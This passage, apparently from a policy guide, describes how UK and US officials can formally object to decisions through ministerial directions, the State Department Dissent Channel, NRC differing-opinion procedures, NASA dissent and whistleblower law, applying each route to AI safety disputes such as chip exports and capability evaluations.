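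The signatories, however, had asked for a decision to be reconsidered. They had not claimed the power to make policy, and a minister can explain a refusal without ceding that power. Dunton (2025) reported in *Civil servants ‘can resign’ if they strongly oppose Gaza policy* that the challenge mechanism the signatories wanted was meant to encourage a "speak-up" culture. Robbins and Dyer mostly listed routes that staff already had. Mark Smith, a diplomat who had resigned over arms sales in August 2024, told the BBC that he had tried every procedure and been "completely ignored". His is only one account, but it is consistent with the lack of response to the July letter.

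It was also doubtful whether the officials could appeal to the Commission. According to the Civil Service Commission's current *Code* page, last updated in August 2026, members of the Diplomatic Service cannot bring complaints. The FCDO employs both diplomats and home civil servants, so two colleagues who signed the same letter might have different rights of appeal. The law that set up the complaints system also covers the diplomats' separate code, which would give an excluded diplomat some grounds to challenge the exclusion. Even a home civil servant would have needed to show a breach of the Code. The High Court had held in 2024 that the Code's duty to obey the law normally includes international law, but the government maintained that its exports were lawful. An official with no part in the exports would also have struggled to show that anyone was requiring them to do wrong.

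British policy did change later, when the government recognized a Palestinian state in September 2025. The reply of May 29 contained nothing to help the signatories judge whether they had contributed. Although they had reached the foreign secretary's office and the two most senior people in the department, they had no right to be told why their argument had failed.

### Ministerial directions

A permanent secretary who objects to a spending proposal is better placed, because the minister must give a written order to proceed. Permanent secretaries are usually also their department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its use of public money. The Treasury requires accounting officers to judge significant proposals against four tests, which an AI project could fail in different ways.

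| Test | What the accounting officer must ask | An AI project that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Does the department have the legal power and the financial authority to spend this money? | A surveillance system that no statute allows the department to operate |
| Propriety | Does the plan meet the standards of conduct that Parliament expects? | A contract steered to a developer in which the minister's adviser owns shares |
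| Value for money | Is it better for the public finances as a whole than the alternatives, including doing nothing? | A system whose likely accidents would cost more than it saves |
| Feasibility | Can the department carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time? | A system due to start work before anyone can monitor it reliably |

If a proposal fails a test, the accounting officer first tells the minister and tries to fix the proposal, perhaps by running a smaller trial. If the minister will not change the plan, the accounting officer writes a formal objection that names the test and asks for a direction, which is a written order for the department to proceed. The minister can then drop the proposal or issue the direction. The accounting officer must carry out a direction, and responsibility for the decision passes to the minister, but a direction cannot make an unlawful act lawful.

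The accounting officer sends the papers to the Treasury and to the head of the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, who normally passes them to the Public Accounts Committee of MPs. The department publishes the letters unless there is a good reason to keep them confidential. Ministers issue a few directions in most years, but they issued more than a dozen in 2020, chiefly because departments had to commit money to the pandemic response faster than they could assess the plans.

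In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, permanent secretary at the Home Office, wrote to the home secretary, Priti Patel, about the Rwanda removals scheme. He accepted that it was regular, proper and feasible. But it would save money only if it deterred people from crossing the Channel in small boats, and he did not think the evidence that it would do so was strong enough to call the scheme value for money. Patel replied that it would be wrong to let a lack of modeling delay the policy, and issued a ministerial direction to proceed. Four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily, by the time Labour abandoned the scheme in July 2024, and the new home secretary, Yvette Cooper, put its cost at £700 million.

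Rycroft's objection did not stop the scheme, but voters and MPs could read it within days, along with Patel's reasons for overruling it. Lammy never gave the FCDO signatories an equivalent reply.

### AI safety as a spending objection

An AI safety objection fits most naturally under the value for money test, but applying the test requires an estimate of how likely a failure is. Suppose a department wants an AI system that would save £40 million a year, and its experts see a 1 in 100 chance each year of a failure costing £10 billion. The expected loss is £100 million a year, so the system is poor value. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to £10 million and the system appears to be good value. No department has a record of past AI catastrophes that it could use to decide between these estimates.

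The Rwanda case suggests a way around this. Rycroft did not have to prove that the scheme would fail, because an accounting officer has to be satisfied that spending *is* good value. A permanent secretary could likewise object that nobody had shown that an AI system's benefits outweighed a serious and poorly understood risk. A minister enthusiastic about AI could answer as Patel did.

An objection on feasibility may be easier to argue because the accounting officer does not have to estimate the odds of disaster. If a minister wants an AI agent to run part of the electricity network by April and the engineers cannot yet shut the agent down safely, the accounting officer can object that the department cannot deliver the plan properly on time.

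Ordinary officials cannot ask for a ministerial direction. An evaluator at the AI Security Institute would have to persuade the permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to object, and the tests for objecting would apply only if the dispute was about the department's use of public money. Many of the AI policies that worry officials cost the government little. Leaving a dangerous model unregulated requires almost no spending, and closing a team that tests such models would save money.

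## Using the State Department Dissent Channel

Since 1972, US State Department staff have been able to use the Dissent Channel to bypass their managers and send objections to foreign policy to the secretary of state. The department's rules require a substantive reply, but not a change in policy. The Foreign Office staff who wrote to David Lammy about Gaza had no right to a reasoned answer.

### Origins in the Vietnam War

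The channel grew out of younger diplomats' anger at the Vietnam War. Sara Berndt, a department historian, and Holly Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, recount its origins in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In 1970 more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter to the secretary of state, William Rogers, opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers at once, but it did not.

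The department was then reviewing its own management, and one of the review's more than 500 recommendations was to let officers submit dissenting statements. The department made this a rule in February 1971 but did not specify who should receive a dissent or what they should do with it. Instructions issued in November added that dissent should stay "in-house", at least at first. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that nobody had to act on a dissent, and asked for an office that would circulate each one and answer it. When the department officially created the Dissent Channel in April 1972, it gave this job to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's strategy office.

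The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration was mainly trying to improve its own reputation when it promoted the channel to reporters as a way for rank-and-file diplomats to influence policy. The order to keep dissent internal also suited Nixon because a leaked letter had just embarrassed him.

### How a message reaches the secretary

Chapter 2 FAM 070 of the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook, governs the channel. The version in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) opens the channel to US citizens who work for the department or three related agencies. It excludes contractors, retirees and foreign nationals, which rules out most of the roughly 50,000 people American embassies hire locally.

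A message must concern "substantive" foreign policy. Complaints about personnel or management do not qualify unless they bear significantly on policy, and reports of lawbreaking, fraud or waste go to the inspector general. Authors should try ordinary channels first. The Policy Planning Staff will advise them in confidence on whether a message qualifies, and may reject one that does not.

The dissenter writes a telegram or memorandum, marks it "Dissent Channel" and classifies it if necessary. Managers cannot edit or block it. An ambassador who receives a message for transmission must have it sent promptly, but sending it does not imply agreement. The Policy Planning Staff then sends copies to the secretary of state and three other senior officials (the secretary's deputy, the executive secretary and the under secretary for political affairs), as well as to whoever chairs the Open Forum. The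 Policy Planning Staff's director must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally reply on the substance within 30 to 60 working days.

Nobody may reveal the author's name or the message's contents outside this group. Managers may not discourage or punish use of the channel, or hold a message against its author in a performance evaluation. An author who suffers reprisal can complain to the inspector general, and the department can discipline the person responsible, up to dismissal. But the chapter is based on the secretary's authority to manage the department, so a secretary can rewrite it.

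The channel's main terms have lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) and The Foreign Service Journal (2022) describe the same deadlines. The largest change is in who can use it. Two of the three related agencies merged into the State Department in 1999, and the Trump administration dismantled the third, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), in 2025. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a neighboring chapter of the manual, still states that staff abroad may use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". The department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) also exempts internal dissent from the advance review required for much of what staff say in public.

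Officials who send a Dissent Channel message must still implement the policy they oppose. The State Department tells applicants on its careers website that staff must publicly defend government policy despite personal reservations, and that anyone who cannot do so may consider other options, including resignation.

### What the messages have changed

Diplomats rarely use the channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The most in one year was 33, in 1977. Earlier figures show a similar pace. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* counts 123 messages from 1971 to 1984, and the Congressional Research Service cites more than 200 by 1995. The department had about 25,000 American staff in 2017, so the average is perhaps one message a year for every 3,000 of them.

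Most messages stay secret for decades. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, had to sue for the early ones. It relied on a 2016 law that stops agencies from withholding internal deliberations more than 25 years old, according to its *2021 Documents in Review* (2021). Most of the recent messages that outsiders know about were leaked, and they may not be typical.

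| Message | Signers | Request | Official response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan, April 1971 | 20, with the consul general's endorsement | Denounce the Pakistani army's atrocities | A reply the next day pointed to conflicting reports | Nixon continued to favor Pakistan |
| Bosnia, 1992 | Not reported | Act against the genocide | Not reported | The Dayton peace accords, in 1995 |
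| Syria, June 2016 | 51 | Use air strikes to push the Assad government into negotiating | Secretary of State John Kerry met some of the signers | President Obama kept the existing policy |
| Travel ban, January 2017 | Nearly 1,000 | Find an alternative to barring travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries | The White House press secretary said objectors could leave | Courts blocked the order, and the administration issued new versions |
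| Kabul, July 2021 | 23 | Speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had helped the United States | Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read and answered it | Evacuation flights began that month; Kabul fell in August |
| Gaza, November 2023 | About 100 on one of several messages | Demand a ceasefire | Blinken told staff that leaders were listening | The United States went on arming Israel |
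| USAID, 2025 | Reportedly hundreds | Keep USAID and its programs | Secretary of State Marco Rubio publicly denied the message existed, according to a signer | The administration closed USAID |

The 1971 *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State* accuses the US government of "moral bankruptcy" for failing to condemn the Pakistani army's killing of civilians. Its signers worked in Dacca, then the capital of East Pakistan, and opened by citing the reform proposals on "openness". They sent it six weeks after the rule that let officers dissent and a year before the Dissent Channel existed, though many accounts treat it as the channel's first message. The telegram lists 20 signers, but later accounts give numbers from 7 to 29.

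The consul general, Archer Blood, thought it inappropriate to sign the telegram while in charge of the post, but he authorized it, wrote that he shared its views, and predicted that the Bengalis would probably win and create an independent Bangladesh. In its reply, the department listed its public statements on the conflict, none of which addressed the atrocities Blood's staff had reported. Nine specialists in Washington wrote to Rogers in support of the telegram. Nixon, who valued Pakistan's president as a friend and wanted his help in approaching China, did not change course. Bangladesh became independent that December.

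Supporters cite Bosnia most often as a success. Both the Congressional Research Service and the Foreign Service Journal say that people credit the 1992 message with helping bring about the Dayton accords, which ended the war. The connection is weak because three years passed between the message and the accords, and in 1995 alone the massacre at Srebrenica, a Croatian and Bosnian ground offensive and a NATO bombing campaign changed the war. The message may have given officials an argument they used later, but neither source identifies a decision it altered.

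A much smaller dispute in 1984 provides better evidence because the Alicia Patterson Foundation identifies who took each side and exactly which words of the policy changed. The US mission in Geneva sent a dissent message objecting to a rule that barred American delegations from voting for any new item in a United Nations budget. The assistant secretary responsible for the rule opposed the message, and a colleague in charge of humanitarian affairs supported it. The dispute went twice to the department's second- and third-ranking officials, who kept the rule but let the US ambassador to the UN, Jeane Kirkpatrick, make exceptions to it.

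The department gave other messages little consideration. When the embassy in Honduras sent one about congressional travel in 1974, the department replied that its current guidance was "adequate", according to History News Network.

Berndt and Holzer argue that messages often have an effect by prompting reviews, changing timetables or bringing new people into a discussion. They had access that outsiders lack, but they also had a reason to think well of the channel. The recent examples they have in mind remain classified. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the public cases that messages may rarely affect policy. Both could be right if messages mainly affect small questions that nobody leaks.

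The Kabul message shows how hard it is to credit dissent with a government action, even when the action soon follows. Embassy staff sent the message on July 13, 2021, warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The next day the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States. Blinken later told Congress that officials had been preparing the operation for weeks, so the message did not start the planning, though it may have added urgency.

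### Confidentiality, leaks and Congress

The travel ban message had almost no chance of staying confidential because staff emailed drafts around to gather signatures. The press had the text before the signers formally submitted it. The number of signatures made the objection newsworthy but probably did little to persuade the secretary, who needs a new fact or argument more than another signature. Leaders also have reason to treat a message as an attack if they expect to read it in the newspaper. In The Foreign Service Journal (2021), Eric Rubin, then president of the diplomats' union, advised members to use the channel only for policy dissent and to keep their messages inside the department. The article lists other ways to raise an issue's profile, such as sending senior leaders a letter with collected signatures or asking to meet them.

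Confidentiality can also conflict with Congress's legitimate interest in what officials warned. In March 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the Kabul message. Blinken refused, arguing that staff would write less candidly if they expected politicians to read their messages, and offered a briefing and a summary instead. McCaul threatened to hold him in contempt. In May the department let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat read the message with the signers' names removed, and it later offered the rest of the committee the same access.

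The compromise protected the signers and let Congress learn what they had warned about. But it came only after a subpoena and a threat of contempt, nearly two years after Kabul fell, so a diplomat cannot count on Congress learning of a dissent message in time to act on it.

### What dissent has cost

Blood suffered professionally for the 1971 telegram even though the department had promised officers that they could dissent without penalty. In *Our Government Has Evidenced Moral Bankruptcy* (2014), an interview published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), Blood recalled being told, perhaps a couple of weeks after the telegram leaked, that he ought to ask for a transfer. He left Dacca in June. The assistant secretary for the region blamed him for leaking the telegram or for classifying it too low. His performance evaluation included an accusation, which he denied,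 that he had encouraged Americans in Dacca to criticize their government. Colleagues later gave him an award for dissent, which Rogers had to present.

Later, stricter rules prohibit this kind of treatment, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviewed dissent procedures at six agencies. Many employees told the group that the procedures were a waste of time and that they feared retaliation. Some said they had faced reprisal for using the procedures, and others said they had not.

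One weakness is that the people who run the channel necessarily learn who has used it. In 2018, the press reported that two officials responsible for the Dissent Channel had sidelined a civil servant they suspected of disloyalty to President Trump. House Democrats called for nonpartisan management of the channel, according to the National Security Archive's *Presidential Records Act Case Draws Attention to White House’s Disappearing Messaging Apps* (2018).

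The Congressional Research Service names four officers who sent Dissent Channel messages about Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Three of them, Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown, also resigned over the war.

### The channel since 2025

The message against closing USAID was an early test of the channel under Rubio. The signers argued that ending foreign aid programs would endanger American personnel, weaken national security, worsen humanitarian crises and violate employees' legal protections. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, gave ten of them an award in October 2025. AFSA's Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries. One of the ten, Eric Burkett, was proud to have signed "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another, Andrea Capellán, said that the secretary had publicly denied the message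 existed. If so, the signers did not even get the acknowledgement that the rules promise.

The department has also stopped telling new staff about the channel during orientation, according to AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which summarizes a December 2025 New York Times report. New diplomats still have the right to use the channel, but they are less likely to do so if they don't know it exists.

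*At the Breaking Point* (2025) reports the results of an AFSA survey that more than 2,100 members answered in August and September 2025. Ninety-eight percent reported lower morale since January, and 77 percent had moderate or major concerns about a new evaluation category that rates employees' "fidelity." Among those rethinking their careers, 41 percent cited fear of being personally targeted. The union was in open conflict with the administration, which had stripped much of the Foreign Service of its bargaining rights. Unhappy members were probably the most likely to respond. Even so, about 2,000 people in a service that had roughly 17,000 at the start of the year said morale had fallen.

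The 1998 rules forbid a supervisor to mark someone down for a dissent message. But a supervisor who knows about the message could now give its author a low score for fidelity without mentioning the message, and the author would struggle to prove the connection.

Diplomats report that even ordinary analysis can get them into trouble. AFSA warned members in August 2025 that others could politicize even discreet statements and use them against the speaker. *Union Says US Diplomats Are Withholding Candid Analysis* reports AFSA's claim that the department had recalled some diplomats from abroad after they sent unwelcome assessments. John Dinkelman, the union's president, would not say how many, for fear of exposing them to further retaliation, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Tommy Pigott, a department spokesperson, replied that Rubio values candid insights but will not tolerate officials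 who use their positions to undermine the president's objectives. Armstrong drew much the same line between advice and obstruction in 1985, but it is hard for a diplomat to know in advance whether a critical message will be treated as one or the other.

Discipline has become less predictable too. The department no longer has to give similar penalties for similar offenses, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026), and it can dismiss staff in Schedule Policy/Career at will. In October 2026 The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, asked the acting inspector general to investigate press reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The group acknowledges that the department denies the reports. The inspector general is also the person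 a dissenter would report reprisal to.

### Objecting to an AI export or treaty decision

Only State Department staff can use the channel, so it is closed to an evaluator at the Commerce Department's testing center. A diplomat could use it to oppose the sale of advanced AI chips to a foreign government, or a decision to reject an international agreement on AI, because both are matters of foreign policy. Unlike a public letter, the message could include classified evidence.

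A Dissent Channel message would carry more weight on a treaty than on an export. The secretary of state oversees most treaty negotiations and advises the president on whether to sign. The Commerce Department licenses exports of AI chips, and the State Department is one of several agencies it consults. The secretary of state could raise a diplomat's objection with the commerce secretary or the White House, but could not decide the matter alone.

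Suppose the administration plans to let a Gulf state buy 100,000 advanced chips, and a diplomat at the embassy learns that a local data center has been renting computing power to a Chinese military contractor. Washington may not know this, and an embassy is well placed to establish the facts. The diplomat should report them through ordinary cables first, and use the Dissent Channel if a manager holds the cable back or Washington ignores it. The Geneva case suggests asking for something narrow, such as shipping the chips in stages and inspecting the data centers before each shipment. A secretary who has already backed the sale could accept that more easily than a demand to cancel it.

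A message arguing that advanced AI is too dangerous to export anywhere would probably fare worse. The Policy Planning Staff has no duty to seek an independent technical review, so the reply may come from people who cannot judge the evidence and already support the policy. The diplomat would get an answer and leave a record that the secretary's office received the warning.

The rules do not require the department to delay the shipment while it prepares a reply, so a reply on the 60th working day, about 12 weeks after the message, could come after the chips are installed and running. Berndt and Holzer note that some authors write to ask for reconsideration before leaders take final action. A diplomat who hears that a license is close to approval should do the same, putting the decision date in the first line and asking the Policy Planning Staff to answer before then.

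## Recording a scientific or technical disagreement in US agencies

Some US agencies have separate procedures for technical objections, such as an engineer's claim that a safety calculation is wrong. The State Department can answer a Dissent Channel message by explaining why the secretary prefers the current policy, but under a technical procedure, experts have to check the objector's evidence and a manager has to explain in writing why the agency accepts or rejects the claim.

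### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has one of the most detailed systems for recording disagreement. Employees who disagree with a draft under review can file a non-concurrence, a written objection that managers must answer before they issue the document. Once the agency has settled its position, employees can file a differing professional opinion, even if they already filed a non-concurrence on the same point.

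The NRC (2023) accepts differing professional opinions on technical, legal and policy positions related to its mission. Filers should normally raise the matter with managers first. They must identify the position they dispute and the document that contains it, explain the safety consequences of leaving the position unchanged, and propose alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and may nominate reviewers.

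A program manager screens the filing and may try to broker a settlement. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the filer's list. The chair cannot be the filer's supervisor or the supervisor's boss, and members should, if possible, have had no part in forming the disputed position. The panel and the filer first agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one the filer asked. The panel must disregard the filer's qualifications and motives.

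The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document usually makes the decision, despite having an obvious stake in it. Filers can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners. They can also ask the agency to publish the case file, but managers decide whether to do so. Throughout the process, filers must carry out their assigned tasks, including those that follow from a decision they opposed.

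Panels sometimes side with the filer. In 2017 an NRC employee argued that inspectors had cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for breaking requirements that did not exist. The panel agreed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. The procedure can therefore also serve employees who think the regulator is too strict. In another case, about running a reactor at Arizona's Palo Verde plant without one of its emergency generators, managers chose three panel members and took one from the filer's list. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *NRC's Decision Making* that this guaranteed management a majority. The panel made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approval, but most of its members backed the agency.

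### Earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008 researchers discovered the Shoreline fault nearby. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported that the Shoreline and two other local faults could shake the site harder than the earthquake used in part of the plant's original design.

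Peck used the non-concurrence process in 2012. He then filed a differing professional opinion on July 19, 2013, and the program's manager accepted it 12 days later, according to Pedersen's *Differing Professional Opinion Involving Diablo Canyon Seismic Issues*.

The dispute was about which earthquake to compare the new faults with. Engineers measure ground shaking as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. The plant's original design included an earthquake of 0.4 *g*. After geologists found the larger Hosgri fault in the 1970s, PG&E also evaluated the plant at 0.75 *g*, but with different engineering assumptions, some less conservative. The shaking that PG&E predicted from the three new faults exceeded 0.4 *g* but not 0.75 *g*.

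Peck's filing, published as the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, treats the lower figure as the plant's "safe shutdown earthquake", the shaking through which essential safety equipment must keep working. Peck concluded that PG&E was operating the reactors outside the terms of their license and needed an amendment. He was concerned that operating outside the design limits erodes the safety margin. He did not claim an immediate safety problem, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*.

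The panel ruled against Peck. It accepted the agency's view that the license did not require PG&E to test newly discovered faults against the 0.4 *g* earthquake, and that the Hosgri evaluation was a suitable comparison. Peck appealed and lost. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that the agency, in its reply, said there was more than one appropriate way to evaluate the new information. New Times' *Solid Ground* reported that the NRC released the reply on September 10, 2014, within an hour of a PG&E announcement that the plant was safe. This was almost 14 months after Peck filed.

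The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* argues that Peck was right, citing internal emails that show NRC reviewers had planned to reject PG&E's request for a license amendment covering the Shoreline fault. The emails suggest that the licensing question was less settled than the final decision implied, but they do not show that the reactors would fail in an earthquake. In *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) acknowledged that the agency had considered his recommendations carefully.

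Nobody in the case disputed that the predicted shaking exceeded 0.4 *g*. Peck lost because officials at the agency that had issued the license interpreted it differently than he did.

### What happened to people who filed

In 2013 the NRC conducted an internal survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Seventy-five percent of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work and 25 percent thought they had missed a promotion, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. A spokesman pointed out that the head of the risk analysis division had objected to a staff paper and still had the job, though only about five months had passed since the objection.

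These figures are hard to interpret because few people file, and those with grievances may be more likely to answer. In 2010, the agency's inspector general looked into the complaints about ratings. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains a study of reprisal, reports that ratings fell after a filing in several cases. The inspector general could not establish that the filing was the cause.

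There is even less evidence on differing professional opinions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blacked out the survey results about them before releasing the study, but someone leaked an unredacted page to the Union of Concerned Scientists. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) inferred from the percentages that nine people had answered in 2013. Every respondent in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent that year.

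The wider staff surveys are more reliable, though they measure fear of reprisal rather than reprisal itself. In 2015, about 15 percent of NRC employees said they would not use the two procedures, and 82 percent of those cited fear of negative consequences as a reason. Keeping copies of earlier performance reviews can help someone who wants to file, since a sudden drop in ratings is easier to challenge with a record of good ones.

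### Faster reviews in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC shortened its procedures for differing professional opinions and non-concurrences. It had aimed to finish a differing professional opinion in 135 business days and often missed that target. The new target is 11 to 21 days, and non-concurrences should take 11 to 15 days instead of 59, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on a case full time, and a screening tool ranks each issue by its importance to safety.

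Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many past cases had little bearing on safety and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had directed the agency to keep the effect of these disputes on its schedules in proportion to their safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also recommended scaling responses in this way.

Faster decisions could help filers, because a ruling that arrives after a reactor has started up is of limited use. The panel report alone used to have a target of 75 business days. But the NRC tested the new timetable on only two cases, both non-concurrences, before adopting it. Under the screening, filers must also first persuade the agency that the issue matters. This would have been awkward for Peck, who was arguing about safety margins and not an imminent accident.

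The records can matter to people outside the agency. On September 18, 2026, two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current rewrite of nuclear regulation. Their letter also demanded management's response to each one (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

### The Energy Department and NASA

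A 2011 Energy Department order created a similar program for technical disputes about the environment, safety and health. It was open to contractors, who run most of the national laboratories. A laboratory scientist could use it to argue that colleagues had misjudged a reactor hazard, but might not be able to use it to argue that they had underestimated what an AI model can reveal about nuclear weapons, because that is a question of national security.

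NASA's dissent process is meant to work before a launch. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during liftoff. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on reentry, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam. The agency then made its engineering and safety officials more independent and formalized a process for dissent.

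Under NASA's dissent process, a team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal review. The two sides then write a joint memorandum that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The memorandum goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can keep appealing as far as NASA's administrator. The memorandum is useful because it separates disputes over facts from disputes over how much risk to accept.

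In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the fuel tank. They chose not to appeal, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle were damaged. Administrator Michael Griffin approved the launch knowing who disagreed and why. Discovery returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin judged the risk correctly.

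### Scientific integrity policies

Most science agencies have scientific integrity policies but no formal panel for technical disputes. The policies forbid data fabrication, plagiarism and political interference with findings. President Obama ordered agencies to adopt such rules in 2009, after years of complaints that officials had restricted what government researchers could publish. In a typical arrangement, a scientific integrity official and a committee have overseen the Environmental Protection Agency's policy since 2012 (EPA, 2018).

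These officials can investigate a complaint and recommend a correction, but they work for the agency whose leaders they may have to criticize. The policies are executive documents, so a president or agency head can rewrite them. The policies also rarely specify a penalty for a political appointee.

A September 2019 dispute at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, showed the limits of scientific integrity policies. President Trump had wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local weather office corrected him. NOAA then issued an unsigned statement disowning the correction. An outside panel found that the acting administrator, Neil Jacobs, and the communications director had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy, but neither was punished. The policy did not cover the Commerce Department officials who had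 pressed for the statement. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Jacobs as NOAA's permanent head.

### The "gold standard" order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that changed who enforces agencies' scientific integrity policies. It requires federal science to be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review, among other things. Until agencies wrote new policies, the order returned them to those in force on January 19, 2021, the day before President Biden took office. It also put a senior political appointee in each agency in charge of judging alleged violations, with the power to have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline.

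The administration argued that public trust in science had fallen and that researchers could not reproduce many published results. In the order, it accused the Biden administration of letting politics shape science, citing pandemic guidance on reopening schools that a teachers' union had helped edit. The order also directed agencies to consider dissenting scientific views.

Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. They worried that because every study has some uncertainty, an appointee who dislikes a result can nearly always find a standard it fails to meet. Few objected to the standards themselves, such as reproducibility and peer review. The order applies to agency heads as well as their staff, but an appointee is unlikely to discipline the person who appointed them.

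In August 2025, several agencies, including NASA and the Energy Department, published plans for carrying out the order. Agencies seldom make internal investigations public, so outsiders have little evidence of how appointees have used their new powers.

### Altering and withholding AI evaluations

CAISI's staff are covered by the scientific integrity policy of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A 2008 Commerce Department order also governs what they publish. These rules clearly apply to an instruction to change a test result. Under White House guidance from 2010, public affairs officers may never direct scientists to alter their findings.

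They are much weaker against an order to withhold results, such as the halt on published evaluations in June 2026. Under the 2008 order, managers review research before publication but may not reject it because of its policy implications. That protection covers only "fundamental research", which excludes proprietary and classified information. Many CAISI evaluations use confidential versions of companies' models. An official report on a model's capabilities may also count as a statement of the agency's position rather than research. An evaluator whose academic paper on testing methods was blocked for political reasons would have a stronger complaint than one whose model evaluation was blocked for the same reasons.

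Biden's 2023 model policy would have helped more, because it said that nobody should suppress or *delay* findings for political purposes. The 2025 order set aside policies based on it, but also directs agencies to publish the data and analysis behind scientific information they expect to substantially affect public policy or private decisions. An evaluator could argue that this includes a test of a leading AI model. However, the agency decides which information qualifies, and the order makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information and gives nobody a right to sue.

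An integrity complaint against the June halt would therefore probably fail. If the White House takes over supervision of the center's staff, NIST's policy will be even less useful, because NIST has no authority over White House officials.

### Objecting to a dangerous-capability test

NIST does not appear to have an equivalent of the NRC's differing professional opinion, so a CAISI evaluator could not insist on an independent panel. The evaluator could still write an objection in the same form and ask for a panel.

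Suppose a draft report concludes that a model gives little help with dangerous virology, because it solved 3 of 40 laboratory problems. An evaluator reruns the test with search tools and more time, and the model solves 14. The success rate has risen from 7.5 to 35 percent. If the trials are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 11 to 44 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The objection should contain:

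- the exact sentence in dispute, with the document's title and date;
- the model version, the state of its safeguards, the prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rules, in enough detail for another team to repeat the test;
- both sets of results, with their uncertainty and a comparison with what people can do without the model;
- the best alternative explanations, such as answers that the model found online or graders who knew which run they were scoring;
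- the likely harm if the report is wrong, and the date by which a correction would still matter;
- a specific request, such as a repeat of the test by a second team before the center sends its report;
- the expertise and security clearances that reviewers need, and the names of suitable people who did not work on the original test.

Classified or proprietary details belong in a separate annex, so that more people can read the main argument.

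The evaluator should also state what success rate the center regards as dangerous and which document sets that threshold. Peck's disagreement at least concerned the terms of a license. If the center has no written threshold, the evaluator should ask its managers to set one before the second team runs the test. Otherwise, the managers could accept the 35 percent result and still leave the report's conclusion unchanged.

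## Making a protected whistleblower disclosure in the United States

An evaluator who cannot get an independent technical review can still report the danger to someone outside the chain of command. If the report qualifies as a protected disclosure, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids managers from punishing the evaluator for it. The Act covers most federal employees, but it does not suspend their duty to implement the policy.

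### What the law protects

The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. It protects employees who disclose information that they reasonably believe is evidence of:

- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety";
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation;
- an abuse of authority;
- gross mismanagement;
- a gross waste of funds.

A mistaken belief is still reasonable if a "disinterested observer" could reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. The employee's motive does not matter, and a spoken warning to a supervisor counts as well as a written one. An evaluator who tells a manager in the corridor that a model is dangerous may have made a protected disclosure, though it will be hard to prove a year later without a note.

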